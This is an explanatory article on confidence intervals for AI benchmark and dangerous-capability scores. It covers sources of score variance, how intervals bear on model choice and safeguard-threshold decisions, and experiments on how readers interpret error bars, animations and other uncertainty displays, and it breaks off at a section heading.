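# Confidence intervals on AI benchmark and dangerous-capability scores: whether they change readers' decisions, and how often developers leave them out

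## What an interval on an AI score measures, and how it can be drawn

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring what an AI model can do, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. A confidence interval is a range around that score, calculated so that if the measurement were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. Developers publish a new model's scores in a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards (some companies call it a model card or model report). Many system cards include dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers compare some of those results with a capability threshold, a level of performance at which they have said they will add safeguards or restrict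 the model.

A reader who sees only "65%" cannot tell whether a repeat of the test would give 64% or 55%. A confidence interval measures less than many readers would expect, and what it measures affects both whether it would change a reader's decision and why a developer might leave it out.

### Why a score is an estimate

Suppose a model answers 100 chemistry questions and gets 65 right. People who use the score usually want to know how well the model handles questions of that kind, not just those 100. On a different but equally good set of 100 questions, the model might have got 61 or 70 right. The 65% is therefore an estimate of the model's accuracy on such questions in general, which nobody can observe directly, much as a poll of 1,000 voters gives an estimate of a country's opinion.

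Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, built the statistics of AI testing on this idea, treating the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The standard error, meaning the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling, then follows from a textbook formula for proportions:

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 65 out of 100, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or about 4.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which is 9.3 points each way, or from about 56% to 74%. The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. By the central limit theorem, an average over many independent questions approximately follows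 that curve. Because n is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

The "95%" describes how reliable the method is. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95 in every 100 of their intervals would contain the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people commonly misread the figure as a 95% probability that the true value lies in one particular range, here 56% to 74%. A Bayesian credible interval does have that meaning, but it requires an assumption about which values were plausible before the test.

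### Three sources of variation

A score can change because of the questions, randomness in the model's answers, or how the tester set up the test. The formula covers the first two.

Questions differ in difficulty, so a different sample of questions would give a different score even if the model always answered in the same way. Wang (2025) calls this data noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, and gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. On such a test, the choice of questions alone typically changes the number of correct answers by about five, so a lead of two is very weak evidence that one model is better. Rerunning the test would not reveal this noise, because every rerun uses the same questions.

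A language model's answers vary from run to run because it picks each word partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They tested three models, each in two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and steers its attempts). They ran every configuration ten times, at two settings of temperature, which controls randomness. The best and worst of ten runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the spread. Small differences in how the computers rounded numbers and batched requests were enough to change the course of an attempt, often within the first few percent of its text.

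An ordinary interval includes this randomness even when the model has attempted each question only once, because every right or wrong mark already mixes difficulty with luck. Miller writes the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) as a sum:

variance of score = (variance between questions + average variance between attempts) / n

*Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), a web page that accompanies Wang's paper, gives a typical standard error of 2.2 points for SWE-bench Verified, and 1.8 points from the questions alone. Since variances add, run-to-run randomness must have a standard error of about 1.3 points. That fits the results of Bjarnason and colleagues, who measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points across runs.

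A developer who runs a test five times and reports the spread of the five totals has therefore measured only the smaller part of the uncertainty. Extra runs also don't make up for a short list of questions. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each under two different prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model. Some testers treat five attempts at each of 99 problems as 495 independent questions. In this data, that mistake made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for judging performance on new problems.

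An ordinary interval takes the test set-up as given, so it captures none of the variation that comes from the testers' choice of prompt wording, scaffold, grader and computers. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the 86 harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffold when attempts spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as wrong. An ordinary interval on 86 questions extends at most 11 points either side of the score, which is less than either gap. One scaffold also came with different tools, so the design of the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. Safety scores also vary with set-up. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the gap between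 a model's highest and lowest safety rate across four configurations averaged 6 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 for DeepSeek V3.2.

How much the set-up affects a score depends heavily on the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the variance of the average score on a sample from AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which other AI models judge the answers. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance, disagreement between judges over particular items for another 17%, and prompt wording on its own for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key and therefore no judge, four different prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Where the set-up matters, adding questions makes the ordinary interval more misleading. The interval keeps shrinking, but the error from using one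 particular judge stays the same size, so the interval contains the true value less and less often.

Faults in the servers and in the tasks themselves also affect scores. While Anthropic was calibrating its servers for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up to 6% of tasks failed because of server errors that mostly had nothing to do with the model's ability. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of that benchmark's 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by as much as 12 points, though the systems' ranking hardly changed.

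### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

Whether the choice of questions should count as a source of uncertainty depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US standards agency NIST published in February as AI 800-3, defines two possible targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

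For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so only the model's randomness can change the result. For generalized accuracy, the questions are themselves a sample, so variance among them widens the interval. On SWE-bench Verified, the 95% interval after a single run is about 2.5 points either side for accuracy on those 500 tasks, and about 4.3 points for accuracy on software repair of that kind. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST notes in its summary of the report. The familiar formula is suited to generalized accuracy and gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

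Most people who consult a score want the wider target, generalized accuracy. Wang makes exceptions for cases where the questions themselves are the goal, such as a published driving-theory test or a list of famous open problems. Generalized accuracy treats the questions as a random sample from a larger set, but benchmark developers rarely choose them that way. Zhou and colleagues concede this about their own problems, which were the most recent ones on a public website. The wider interval is therefore reliable only to the extent that the questions represent the rest of the set.

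NIST's report also proposes a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. In a comparison of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, the statistical model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

### The standard formulas and the objection from small tests

None of Miller's formulas was new to statistics. When he wrote, AI researchers usually printed the highest score in bold without reporting its statistical uncertainty. He named Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as exceptions. Besides the basic standard error, he recommended two adjustments that later work has relied on.

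When two models answer the same questions, they tend to get the same ones wrong, so a tester comparing them should compute the interval from the question-by-question differences. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, separate intervals can establish a difference only if it reaches about 11 points. Pairing the questions and averaging several answers to each lowers that to between two and four points. Averaging helps far more here than it does for a single score, because pairing removes much of the noise from the questions and most of what remains comes from randomness in the answers.

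Miller's other adjustment is for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. These carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading test, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), unadjusted 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when 100 maths problems came from 100 separate templates, but 51% of the time when they came from only ten, although the intervals were just as wide.

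Bowyer and colleagues object that the standard interval relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples, while many specialised AI tests have only a few dozen questions. They simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores and checked how often each type of interval contained the true score. The standard 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time on tests of 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests. The formula fails at scores of 0% and 100%. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, its score and standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies certainty that the model can never succeed.

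They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that works properly near 0% and 100%. For 65 out of 100, the change is trivial, and Wilson's method gives about 55% to 74%. For 0 out of 20, it gives 0% to 16%, which could matter a good deal if the task is a cyberattack. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran further simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items and built the results into evalstats, a software tool that does not compute any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

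### Drawing the interval

The most common way to draw an interval is an error bar, a line through the plotted score that marks a range. The bar can show a confidence interval, a standard error or something else, and readers can't tell which from the picture alone. For a score of 65 out of 100, a standard error bar would run from 60% to 70%, and a 95% confidence interval would run from 56% to 74%. Even researchers confuse the two.

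Other displays replace the two endpoints with a distribution of plausible values, which a tester can get from a Bayesian calculation or approximate by resampling the results. In a gradient plot, colour is strongest around the most plausible values and fades as plausibility falls, so the range has no hard edge. Arawjo's tool prints gradient plots for AI scores, and *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics* (Petek, Nabergoj and Štrumbelj, 2025) describes a compact version, the density strip. None of these displays can show uncertainty that the calculation left out, such as the choice of judge.

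A quantile dotplot shows the distribution as a small number of equally likely dots. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. For the model that scored 65 out of 100, three dots would fall above 70%, so a reader could count them and get a 15% chance that the true score is above 70%.

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw from the distribution, such as 63%, then 71%, then 66%. The reader judges the uncertainty from how much the mark moves between frames. If the plot compares two models, each frame shows a draw for both, and the reader can see how often the models switch order.

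## When an interval should change a decision

Some readers should make the same choice whether or not they see an interval. Suppose a company is choosing between two models that cost the same, has installed neither, and has no reason to favour either developer. The company is risk-neutral, meaning it wants as many correct answers as possible on average and doesn't mind how far the result might vary around that average. If one model scores 74% and the other 71%, the company should buy the one that scored 74%, however wide the intervals are. With wide intervals, that choice could easily be wrong, but choosing the lower scorer would be wrong more often.

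### Choosing the higher score

Miller gives a fictional example in which two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, take three tests. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. Only the MATH lead is statistically significant, meaning that its 95% interval excludes zero, so Miller concludes that a careful analyst would not call Dreadnought the better model. That is sound advice about what a researcher can claim, but a risk-neutral buyer who cares equally about all three tests should still favour Dreadnought, because it is ahead by 1.1 points on average and the buyer has no better estimate to act on.

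Research on choosing medical treatments supports the buyer. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) judges a decision rule by its regret, which is the chance that the rule picks the worse option multiplied by how much worse that option is. The paper reports that, in common settings, choosing the treatment with the best average result in a trial comes close to minimizing the largest possible regret.

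Suppose the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 2 points. If the models truly differ by half a point, a buyer who picks the higher-scoring model will choose the worse one 40% of the time, but will lose only 0.2 points on average. If they differ by 6 points, the buyer will choose wrongly about once in 700 tries. The buyer's average loss is largest, at 0.34 points, when the true gap is about 1.5 points. A second buyer keeps the current model unless a newcomer's lead is statistically significant. If the newcomer is really 3.3 points better, this buyer will reject it 62% of the time and lose about 2 points on average, six times the first buyer's largest average loss.

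In 2016, Manski and Tetenov made a broader case against using significance tests to choose treatments. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), they objected that the theory of testing does not justify its conventional error rates and applies only to choices between two treatments. A company choosing a model may have dozens of options.

### Switching costs and the option to test more

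A switching cost does not by itself make the interval relevant. If rebuilding its software around a new model would cost a company as much as 2 points of accuracy are worth, it should switch when the expected gain is more than 2 points. The interval starts to matter when the company also has expectations of its own. Suppose it believes that the true gaps between rival models follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, so that about two-thirds of gaps are smaller than 3 points. A new model then beats the current one by 3 points on a test. The company should discount that lead according to how noisy the test is:

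expected gain = measured lead × 3² / (3² + standard error²)

If the lead has a standard error of 1.5 points, the expected gain is 2.4 points and the company should switch. If the standard error is 3 points, the expected gain falls to 1.5 points and the company should not switch.

Uncertainty also matters when a buyer cannot recover a cost, because the buyer could wait and learn more before paying it. In *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011) applied this reasoning to NICE, which appraises treatments for Britain's National Health Service. They concluded that a treatment must be expected to offer value for money to be approved, but that this is not enough on its own. If approval would commit money that the health service could not recover, or would prevent a trial that could settle the question, NICE may do better to allow the treatment only within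 research. The price at which outright approval makes sense is therefore lower than the average results alone would suggest. The same reasoning applies to a company that would need months of engineering work to adopt a model, but hardly applies to one that can switch models by changing a setting.

Delaying a decision for another test is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision, and a useful test may have to be large. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a benchmark needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between two models. In another of his examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

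### A threshold with unequal losses

The interval can matter most when one mistake is far worse than the other. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if its true score on a test of cyberattack skills is above 80%. The model scores 70%. Leaving out safeguards the model needs would be 30 times as bad as adding safeguards it doesn't need.

Let p be the chance that the true score is above 80%. If the cost of unnecessary safeguards is 1, adding them has an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving them out has an expected cost of 30p. Safeguards therefore pay when

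30p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/31, or about 3.2%.

The value of p depends on the standard error as well as the score. If the standard error is 6 points, the threshold is 1.67 standard errors above the score, and 4.8% of a normal curve lies beyond that point. If it is 3 points, the threshold is 3.33 standard errors above the score, and 0.04% of the curve lies beyond it. A test of separate right-or-wrong questions would need about 58 questions for a standard error of 6 points and about 233 for 3 points.

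| Standard error | Chance that the true score is above 80% | Expected cost of adding safeguards | Expected cost of leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 4.8% | 0.95 | 1.43 |
| 3 points | 0.04% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The developer should add safeguards after the smaller test but not after the larger one, although both scores are 70%. Further testing is also worth more after the smaller test. When the standard error is 6 points, learning the true score for certain is worth 0.95, because that is the expected loss from the best choice available without it. When the standard error is 3 points, the same knowledge is worth only 0.01.

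If leaving out a needed safeguard is k times as bad as adding an unnecessary one, the developer should add safeguards once p, the probability that the true score is above the threshold, exceeds 1/(k + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%, so the developer needs to know only whether the score is above or below the threshold, and the interval doesn't affect the decision. Checking whether a 95% interval reaches the threshold isn't enough either. Only 2.5% of the curve lies above the top of the interval, so that check gives the right answer in general only if leaving out a needed safeguard is 39 times as bad as adding an unnecessary one. If it is ten times as bad, the cutoff is 9.1%, and the developer should leave the safeguards out even though the wider interval extends to 82%.

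These chances rest on two assumptions. One is that a normal curve describes the uncertainty. The other is a flat prior, meaning that before the test the developer considered every true score equally plausible. Both can affect the decision:

- If the standard error of 6 points came from a test of 60 questions with 42 right, an exact calculation with a flat prior puts p at about 2.6%, which is just below the cutoff.
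- If similar models had led the developer to expect a score of about 60%, give or take 6 points, p would fall to about 0.02%.

The published standard error may itself be too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the 3-point figure here, the real standard error would be between 5 and 7.5 points, and p would be between 2.3% and 9.1%. The developer could then no longer be sure that leaving out the safeguards was right.

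When a model must exceed a strict minimum, the lower scorer can be more likely to qualify. Suppose a hospital can use a model only if its true accuracy is above 80%. One model scores 76% with a standard error of 2 points, and another scores 75% with a standard error of 5. Under the same assumptions, the first has a 2% chance of exceeding 80% and the second has a 16% chance, so the second is the better candidate for further testing.

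### Comparing two models on the same questions

Pairing the questions, as Miller recommends, can also change a reader's decision. Suppose models A and B answer the same 400 questions. A gets 284 right (71%) and B gets 296 right (74%). The 95% intervals are 66.6% to 75.4% for A and 69.7% to 78.3% for B. Because the intervals overlap, many readers would conclude that the test cannot separate the models.

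The individual answers contain more information. Both models are right on 274 questions and both are wrong on 94, and none of those 368 questions favours either model. Of the other 32, B alone is right on 22 and A alone on 10. Scoring each question as +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise gives an average of 12/400, or 3 points. The standard error of that average is

√( (32/400 − 0.03²) / 400 ) = 1.4 points

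The 95% interval for B's lead is therefore 3 points plus or minus about 2.8, which narrowly excludes zero. An exact test that treats the 32 questions as coin flips gives a p-value (the chance of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good) of 0.0501, just above the usual 0.05 limit.

If the models had answered separate sets of 400 questions, the interval around the same 3-point lead would have been 6.2 points either side. That would change the decision for the company that needs a 2-point gain to justify switching. Its expected gain from moving to B is about 2.5 points with the paired standard error, but about 1.4 with the unpaired one.

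Checking whether two intervals overlap is misleading even when the samples are separate. Independent errors partly cancel, so two margins of 4.4 points combine to 6.2 points rather than 8.8. Cumming (2008) calculated in *Inference by eye* that when two independent 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01. The p-value reaches 0.05 only when the intervals overlap by about half the length of one arm (the distance from the score to the end of its interval). In simulations from *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals for samples from identical populations overlapped more than 99% of the time, so the overlap rule is much stricter than a 5% test. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to matching a 5% test. In the AI example, even the 84% intervals overlap by more than 3 points. They would still mislead a reader, because neither interval shows how often the models miss the same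 questions.

A reader who judges by overlap will therefore tend to miss real differences. Two models differ significantly if their 95% intervals don't overlap, but when the intervals do overlap, the reader has to look at the difference itself. Developers can help by publishing an interval for each important comparison. Wang shows that, in general, one error bar per model cannot serve every comparison on a leaderboard, because two similar models share more of their mistakes than two very different ones. For readers who have only separate scores, Wang suggests assuming that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one score, which holds on many benchmarks. By that rule, B would need to lead by about 4.4 points, so a reader without the individual answers would miss a difference that the paired calculation detects.

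### Measuring what a display is worth

How much an interval could help depends on the decision, and an experiment on charts needs some way to measure it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, proposed comparing real participants with an imaginary one who makes perfect use of whatever information is available. The imaginary participant takes the experiment once without seeing the charts, knowing only how often each situation occurs, and once with the charts. The researchers call the average score without charts the rational baseline and the score with them the rational benchmark. The gap between the two is the value of information, the most that the display can add to anyone's expected score. Real participants' results can then go on the same scale:

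share of the value obtained = (participants' score − baseline) / (benchmark − baseline)

The paper's main example is deciding whether to salt a car park before a cold night. Failing to salt when it freezes loses 100 points, and salting when it doesn't freeze loses 10, so salting is better when the chance of frost is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, which the paper rounds to 10%. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, which makes the chance of frost 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. Someone who sees only the forecast low knows that the chance averages 8%, never salts, and loses an average of 7.96 points a night. Someone who also sees the interval salts when the standard deviation is 4 or 5 degrees, and loses an average of 5.69. The interval therefore saves 2.27 points a night, while the forecast low alone saves nothing because it never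 changes. A gradient plot or a hypothetical outcome plot would save a perfect reader the same amount, so any difference between these displays in practice must come from how people use them.

The same calculation applies to the safeguards example. Suppose the developer knows that half of such tests have a standard error of 6 points and half have 3, but sees only the score of 70%. The average chance of exceeding the threshold is 2.4%, so the developer always leaves the safeguards out, with an expected loss of 0.72. If the developer also sees the interval, it adds safeguards only after the noisier tests, and the expected loss falls to 0.48. Reporting the interval therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.24, about a quarter of the loss from adding unnecessary safeguards. The interval would have no value for the risk-neutral buyer at the start of this section.

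Wu and colleagues also separate two reasons people fall short of the benchmark. People may not take in the differences between charts (belief loss), or they may take them in but choose badly (optimization loss). To tell these apart, the researchers calculate how well a rational agent could do if it saw only the participants' answers. If those answers vary reliably with the true situation, participants must have learned something from the charts, even if they chose poorly.

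When Wu and colleagues applied the method to two award-winning experiments, they found that people could have scored well without using the charts. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) had asked people to decide when to leave for a bus, and reported that with one quantile dotplot more than 95% of decisions earned at least 80% of the best possible score. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the charts and always left at the best fixed time would earn between 90% and 96% of it. Each bus also had a different average arrival time, so a perfect reader who knew the set of buses could work out the whole distribution from the average alone and would gain nothing from seeing the uncertainty. In a fantasy-sports experiment by Kale and colleagues (2021), ignoring the charts would have earned about 89% of the best score. People had more incentive to use the charts in the sports experiment,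 where doing so could increase a perfect reader's pay by about 31%, compared with only 2 to 7% in the bus experiment.

### Experiments without a correct decision

Many experiments don't define the decision well enough for this calculation. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call a choice a mistake only if participants had enough information to work out the right one. Participants need to know which choices they have, what might turn out to be true, how each choice would score in each case, and how the information they see relates to the truth. Hullman, Kale and Hartline published the paper in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

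They checked 46 studies of people making decisions with help from AI, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39, the task had a correct answer that participants could not know in advance, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one version of the experiment. Most of the 39 also scored answers by a different rule from the one that set participants' pay. They say their requirements also apply to experiments on uncertainty displays, but the sample did not cover studies of charts, so the 26% cannot be applied to those experiments.

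In one of their invented examples, participants see a chart of an election forecast and say whether they would vote for their candidate. They earn a bonus if the candidate wins a simulated election, but voting is free and has no effect on the simulation. Researchers then find that one chart makes people's choices depend more on how close the race is, and conclude that it leads to better decisions. Neither choice is better than the other, so the conclusion has no basis. Charging participants to vote would create a correct answer, but not a useful one, because anyone who understood the simulation would never vote.

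Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment should tell participants what goal to pursue, even though nobody gives real voters a scoring rule. Real voters have goals of their own, such as feeling like a good citizen, and people don't necessarily bring those goals into an experiment. If the instructions leave the goal open, participants will guess at it in different ways, and the researcher can't tell a bad decision from a different guess. Hullman and colleagues use the rational choice as a reference point for measuring what people actually do, without assuming that people are perfectly rational.

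An experiment that doesn't define the decision problem can still show that one display changes people's choices more than another. For example, researchers could show people an AI score with and without its interval, ask whether they would release the model, and count how many answers changed. To find out whether the answers improved, the researchers would also have to tell participants how harmful a wrong release and an unnecessary delay would each be.

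## Experiments on what lay readers understand from uncertainty displays

An interval can improve a reader's decision only if the reader first understands what it shows. Several teams have measured readers' judgements, meaning what they believe a chart shows, by giving people charts of seawater samples, job figures, opinion polls or drug trials and comparing their answers with the statistically correct ones. None of these teams used AI scores, so applying their results to readers of system cards means extrapolating from other subjects.

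### Estimating how often one quantity exceeds another

Someone comparing two AI models may want to know how likely the higher scorer is to be really better. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) tested how well people make a similar estimate, using 288 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw the concentrations of two chemicals, A and B, in many vials of seawater and estimated how many vials out of 100 would have more B than A. A final question added a third chemical, C. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

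Each participant used one of three displays, with 96 people per display. The error bars had a line at the average and covered 95% of the vials. The width of a violin plot at each height showed how many vials had that concentration. The hypothetical outcome plots showed one vial per frame and changed frames every 0.4 seconds, though viewers could pause or step through them. The table gives the average error in percentage points. Its last column, added for comparison, gives the error of someone who always answered 50.

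| Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars | Always answering 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 | 9 |
| 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 | 26 |
| 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 | 46 |
| 85% (A and B rise and fall together) | 10 | 63 | 60 | 35 |
| 66% (B exceeds both A and C) | 14 | 37 | 36 | 16 |

In nine of the ten results for violin plots and error bars, people did worse than if they had always answered 50%. Many answered below 50% even though B had the higher average. This surprised the researchers, who checked their instructions and records for faults and found none. They suspect that many people did not know how to make a good guess, or answered an easier question, such as how far apart the averages were. People who saw the animation did far better, but they beat a constant answer of 50% by a wide margin only when the correct answer was 76% or more.

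In both the 59% and 85% questions, B's average was 5 units above A's and the spreads were the same. The only important difference was that in the 85% question, a vial with a lot of A usually had a lot of B too. Separate error bars and violin plots can't show this because they describe one chemical at a time. The animation shows it because each frame takes A and B from the same vial.

Two AI models that answer the same questions are in a similar position. In the earlier example, where model B led model A by 3 points on 400 questions, an animation that drew a fresh set of questions for both models at once would show B ahead in about 98% of frames. If the developer animated each model's interval separately, B would be ahead in only about 83%.

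For a single quantity, the animation had little advantage. When the values varied widely, people who saw it misjudged the average by 9.6 units, against 4.2 with violin plots and 2.1 with error bars, which marked the average with a line. Participants also estimated how often a chemical would exceed a given level. In three of the four cases, their estimates were off by between 6 and 14 points with every display. In the fourth, where the spread was small and the level was close to the average, they were off by 14 points with the animation, 21 with error bars and 35 with violin plots. Checking one model's score against a capability threshold is the same kind of task, so the case for using animation is much weaker there than for comparing two models.

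There are two further reasons for caution in applying the results to AI scores. The error bars showed the spread of individual results (outcome uncertainty), whereas a confidence interval on a benchmark score shows uncertainty about an average (inferential uncertainty). Hullman and colleagues chose outcome uncertainty to keep misunderstandings of statistical inference out of the experiment, but readers of a system card would have those misunderstandings. The researchers also left out a chart of the difference between B and A, because they wanted displays that readers could use to answer many questions. A developer that plots the difference with its own interval would have less need for an animation.

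### Why animation can help, and what it costs

An animation lets viewers estimate a probability by counting frames. If B is higher in 17 of 20 frames, a viewer can answer 85% without knowing what a standard error is. It is less clear whether people actually count. In informal trials before the seawater experiment, some people counted silently and others formed an impression in some other way.

Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, used a task closer to reading the news, adapted from a New York Times graphic. Participants played a newspaper editor who had to choose between a headline about job growth and one about no growth, based on 12 months of simulated job figures. Two reference charts beside the figures showed how such data would vary if hiring stayed flat at 150,000 jobs a month, or if it rose steadily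 to 350,000. In the first experiment, 50 people each made 60 judgements with error bars on the reference charts and 60 with animated bars.

The researchers measured how strong the evidence had to be for a person to be correct about 75% of the time. They defined strength as how many times more probable the year's figures were under one trend than under the other. To reach that accuracy, people needed evidence about a fifth as strong with the animation as with error bars (95% interval: 6% to 72%).

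That result could have come from the movement or from showing individual samples instead of a summary. A second experiment tried to separate the two by comparing animated lines with a still chart of 50 overlaid lines, with different people using each display. At 0.4 seconds per frame, the necessary ratio with animation was about 6% of the ratio with the still chart (95% interval from under 1% to 55%). At 0.1 seconds per frame, the gain was smaller and the interval included no gain. Most people did about equally well with every display, and the average differed mainly because a few people, most of whom had the still chart, could hardly do the task. Animation may therefore do more to prevent serious confusion than to help the typical reader.

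In the seawater experiment, the median participant took 544 seconds to finish the whole study with the animation and 451 with either still display, though the difference in average times was not statistically significant. The median viewer of the animation saw 89 frames per screen, which takes about 36 seconds.

A viewer who stops early also sees only a small sample, and the sampling error shrinks with more frames, just as a benchmark score's does with more questions. Hullman and colleagues give an example in which the true probability is 66%. A viewer who counts perfectly for 25 frames, or ten seconds, will get within 19 points of the truth 95% of the time. After 100 frames, that margin falls to 9 points. But small samples cannot explain most of the error in their own experiment. A viewer who counted 89 frames perfectly would be off by about 4 points on average when the true probability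 was 66%, while participants were off by 14.

An animation also can't play in a printed report. A developer could print the frames side by side, but few pages have room for 90 small charts, and a reader who sees only 25 has the same 19-point margin. A quantile dotplot avoids that problem because its dots mark evenly spaced quantiles of the distribution instead of random draws, and readers can still count them. The seawater experiment did not include a quantile dotplot.

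### Values inside a bar seem likelier

When a bar chart shows an average, people tend to think that values inside the bar are more likely than values outside it that are equally far from the average. Newman and Scholl (2012) named this the within-the-bar bias in *Bar Graphs Depicting Averages are Perceptually Misinterpreted*. They found it in students, other adults and online participants, and even in charts whose bars hung down from the top.

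In *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (2014), Correll and Gleicher tested whether the bias also affects predictions from a confidence interval. They showed 96 Mechanical Turk workers 36 charts each, presented as polls, snowfall forecasts or fund payout forecasts. Each chart had one estimate with its 95% interval, and a red dot 5, 10 or 15 points above or below the estimate. Participants rated how likely the dot was as the real outcome, from 1 to 7, and predicted whether the real outcome would be above or below it.

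A dot 10 points below the estimate is as plausible as one 10 points above, but people who saw bars with error bars rated the lower dots as significantly more likely. The researchers found no significant bias with the other three displays, which look the same above and below the estimate: a violin plot, a box plot adapted to show the 50% and 95% intervals, and a gradient plot that was solid across the whole 95% interval and faded only beyond it. People also made slightly worse predictions with bars, choosing the more probable side of the dot 83% of the time, compared with 87% with box plots and 89% with gradient or violin plots.

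If the bias carries over to AI scores, it would be most harmful when a dangerous-capability score falls just short of a threshold. If a bar ends at 70% and the threshold is 80%, readers would tend to underestimate the chance that the model's true score reaches 80%, because the threshold is outside the bar.

Adding an interval to the bar doesn't remove the bias, which Newman and Scholl found with and without error bars. In *Estimating Bar Graph Averages*, Kang, Ji and colleagues (2021) also found no improvement from confidence intervals or from an outline around the chart, but they reduced the bias by using cumulative bars in different tones and by telling people to judge from a dot at the end of each bar.

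Correll and Gleicher also tried moving information from the chart into text, in an experiment with 48 people. When they described the possible outcome in words but kept the error bars, the bias remained, with a gap of 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. When they also put the margin of error in words, under a plain bar chart, the bias disappeared, but people predicted the more probable side only 62% of the time, compared with 92% when the error bars were visible. They were also more confident (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9). A developer who prints a plain bar chart of scores with the margins of error in a caption presents uncertainty in much the same way.

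Researchers disagree about how many people have the within-the-bar bias and why. Kerns and Wilmer argued in 2021 that some readers make a "bar-tip limit error": they mistake an average for a count, and so believe that no value can lie above the top of the bar. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of participants make this error, which could be enough to bias the group's average. Reimann's *Perception of means in bar charts* has since reported the within-the-bar bias without the bar-tip limit error, which suggests that mistaking averages for counts is not the whole explanation. A developer can easily avoid the problem by plotting each score as a dot with an interval instead of a bar. This display has the symmetry Correll and Gleicher recommend, though they did not test it.

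### The end of the error bar as a cliff

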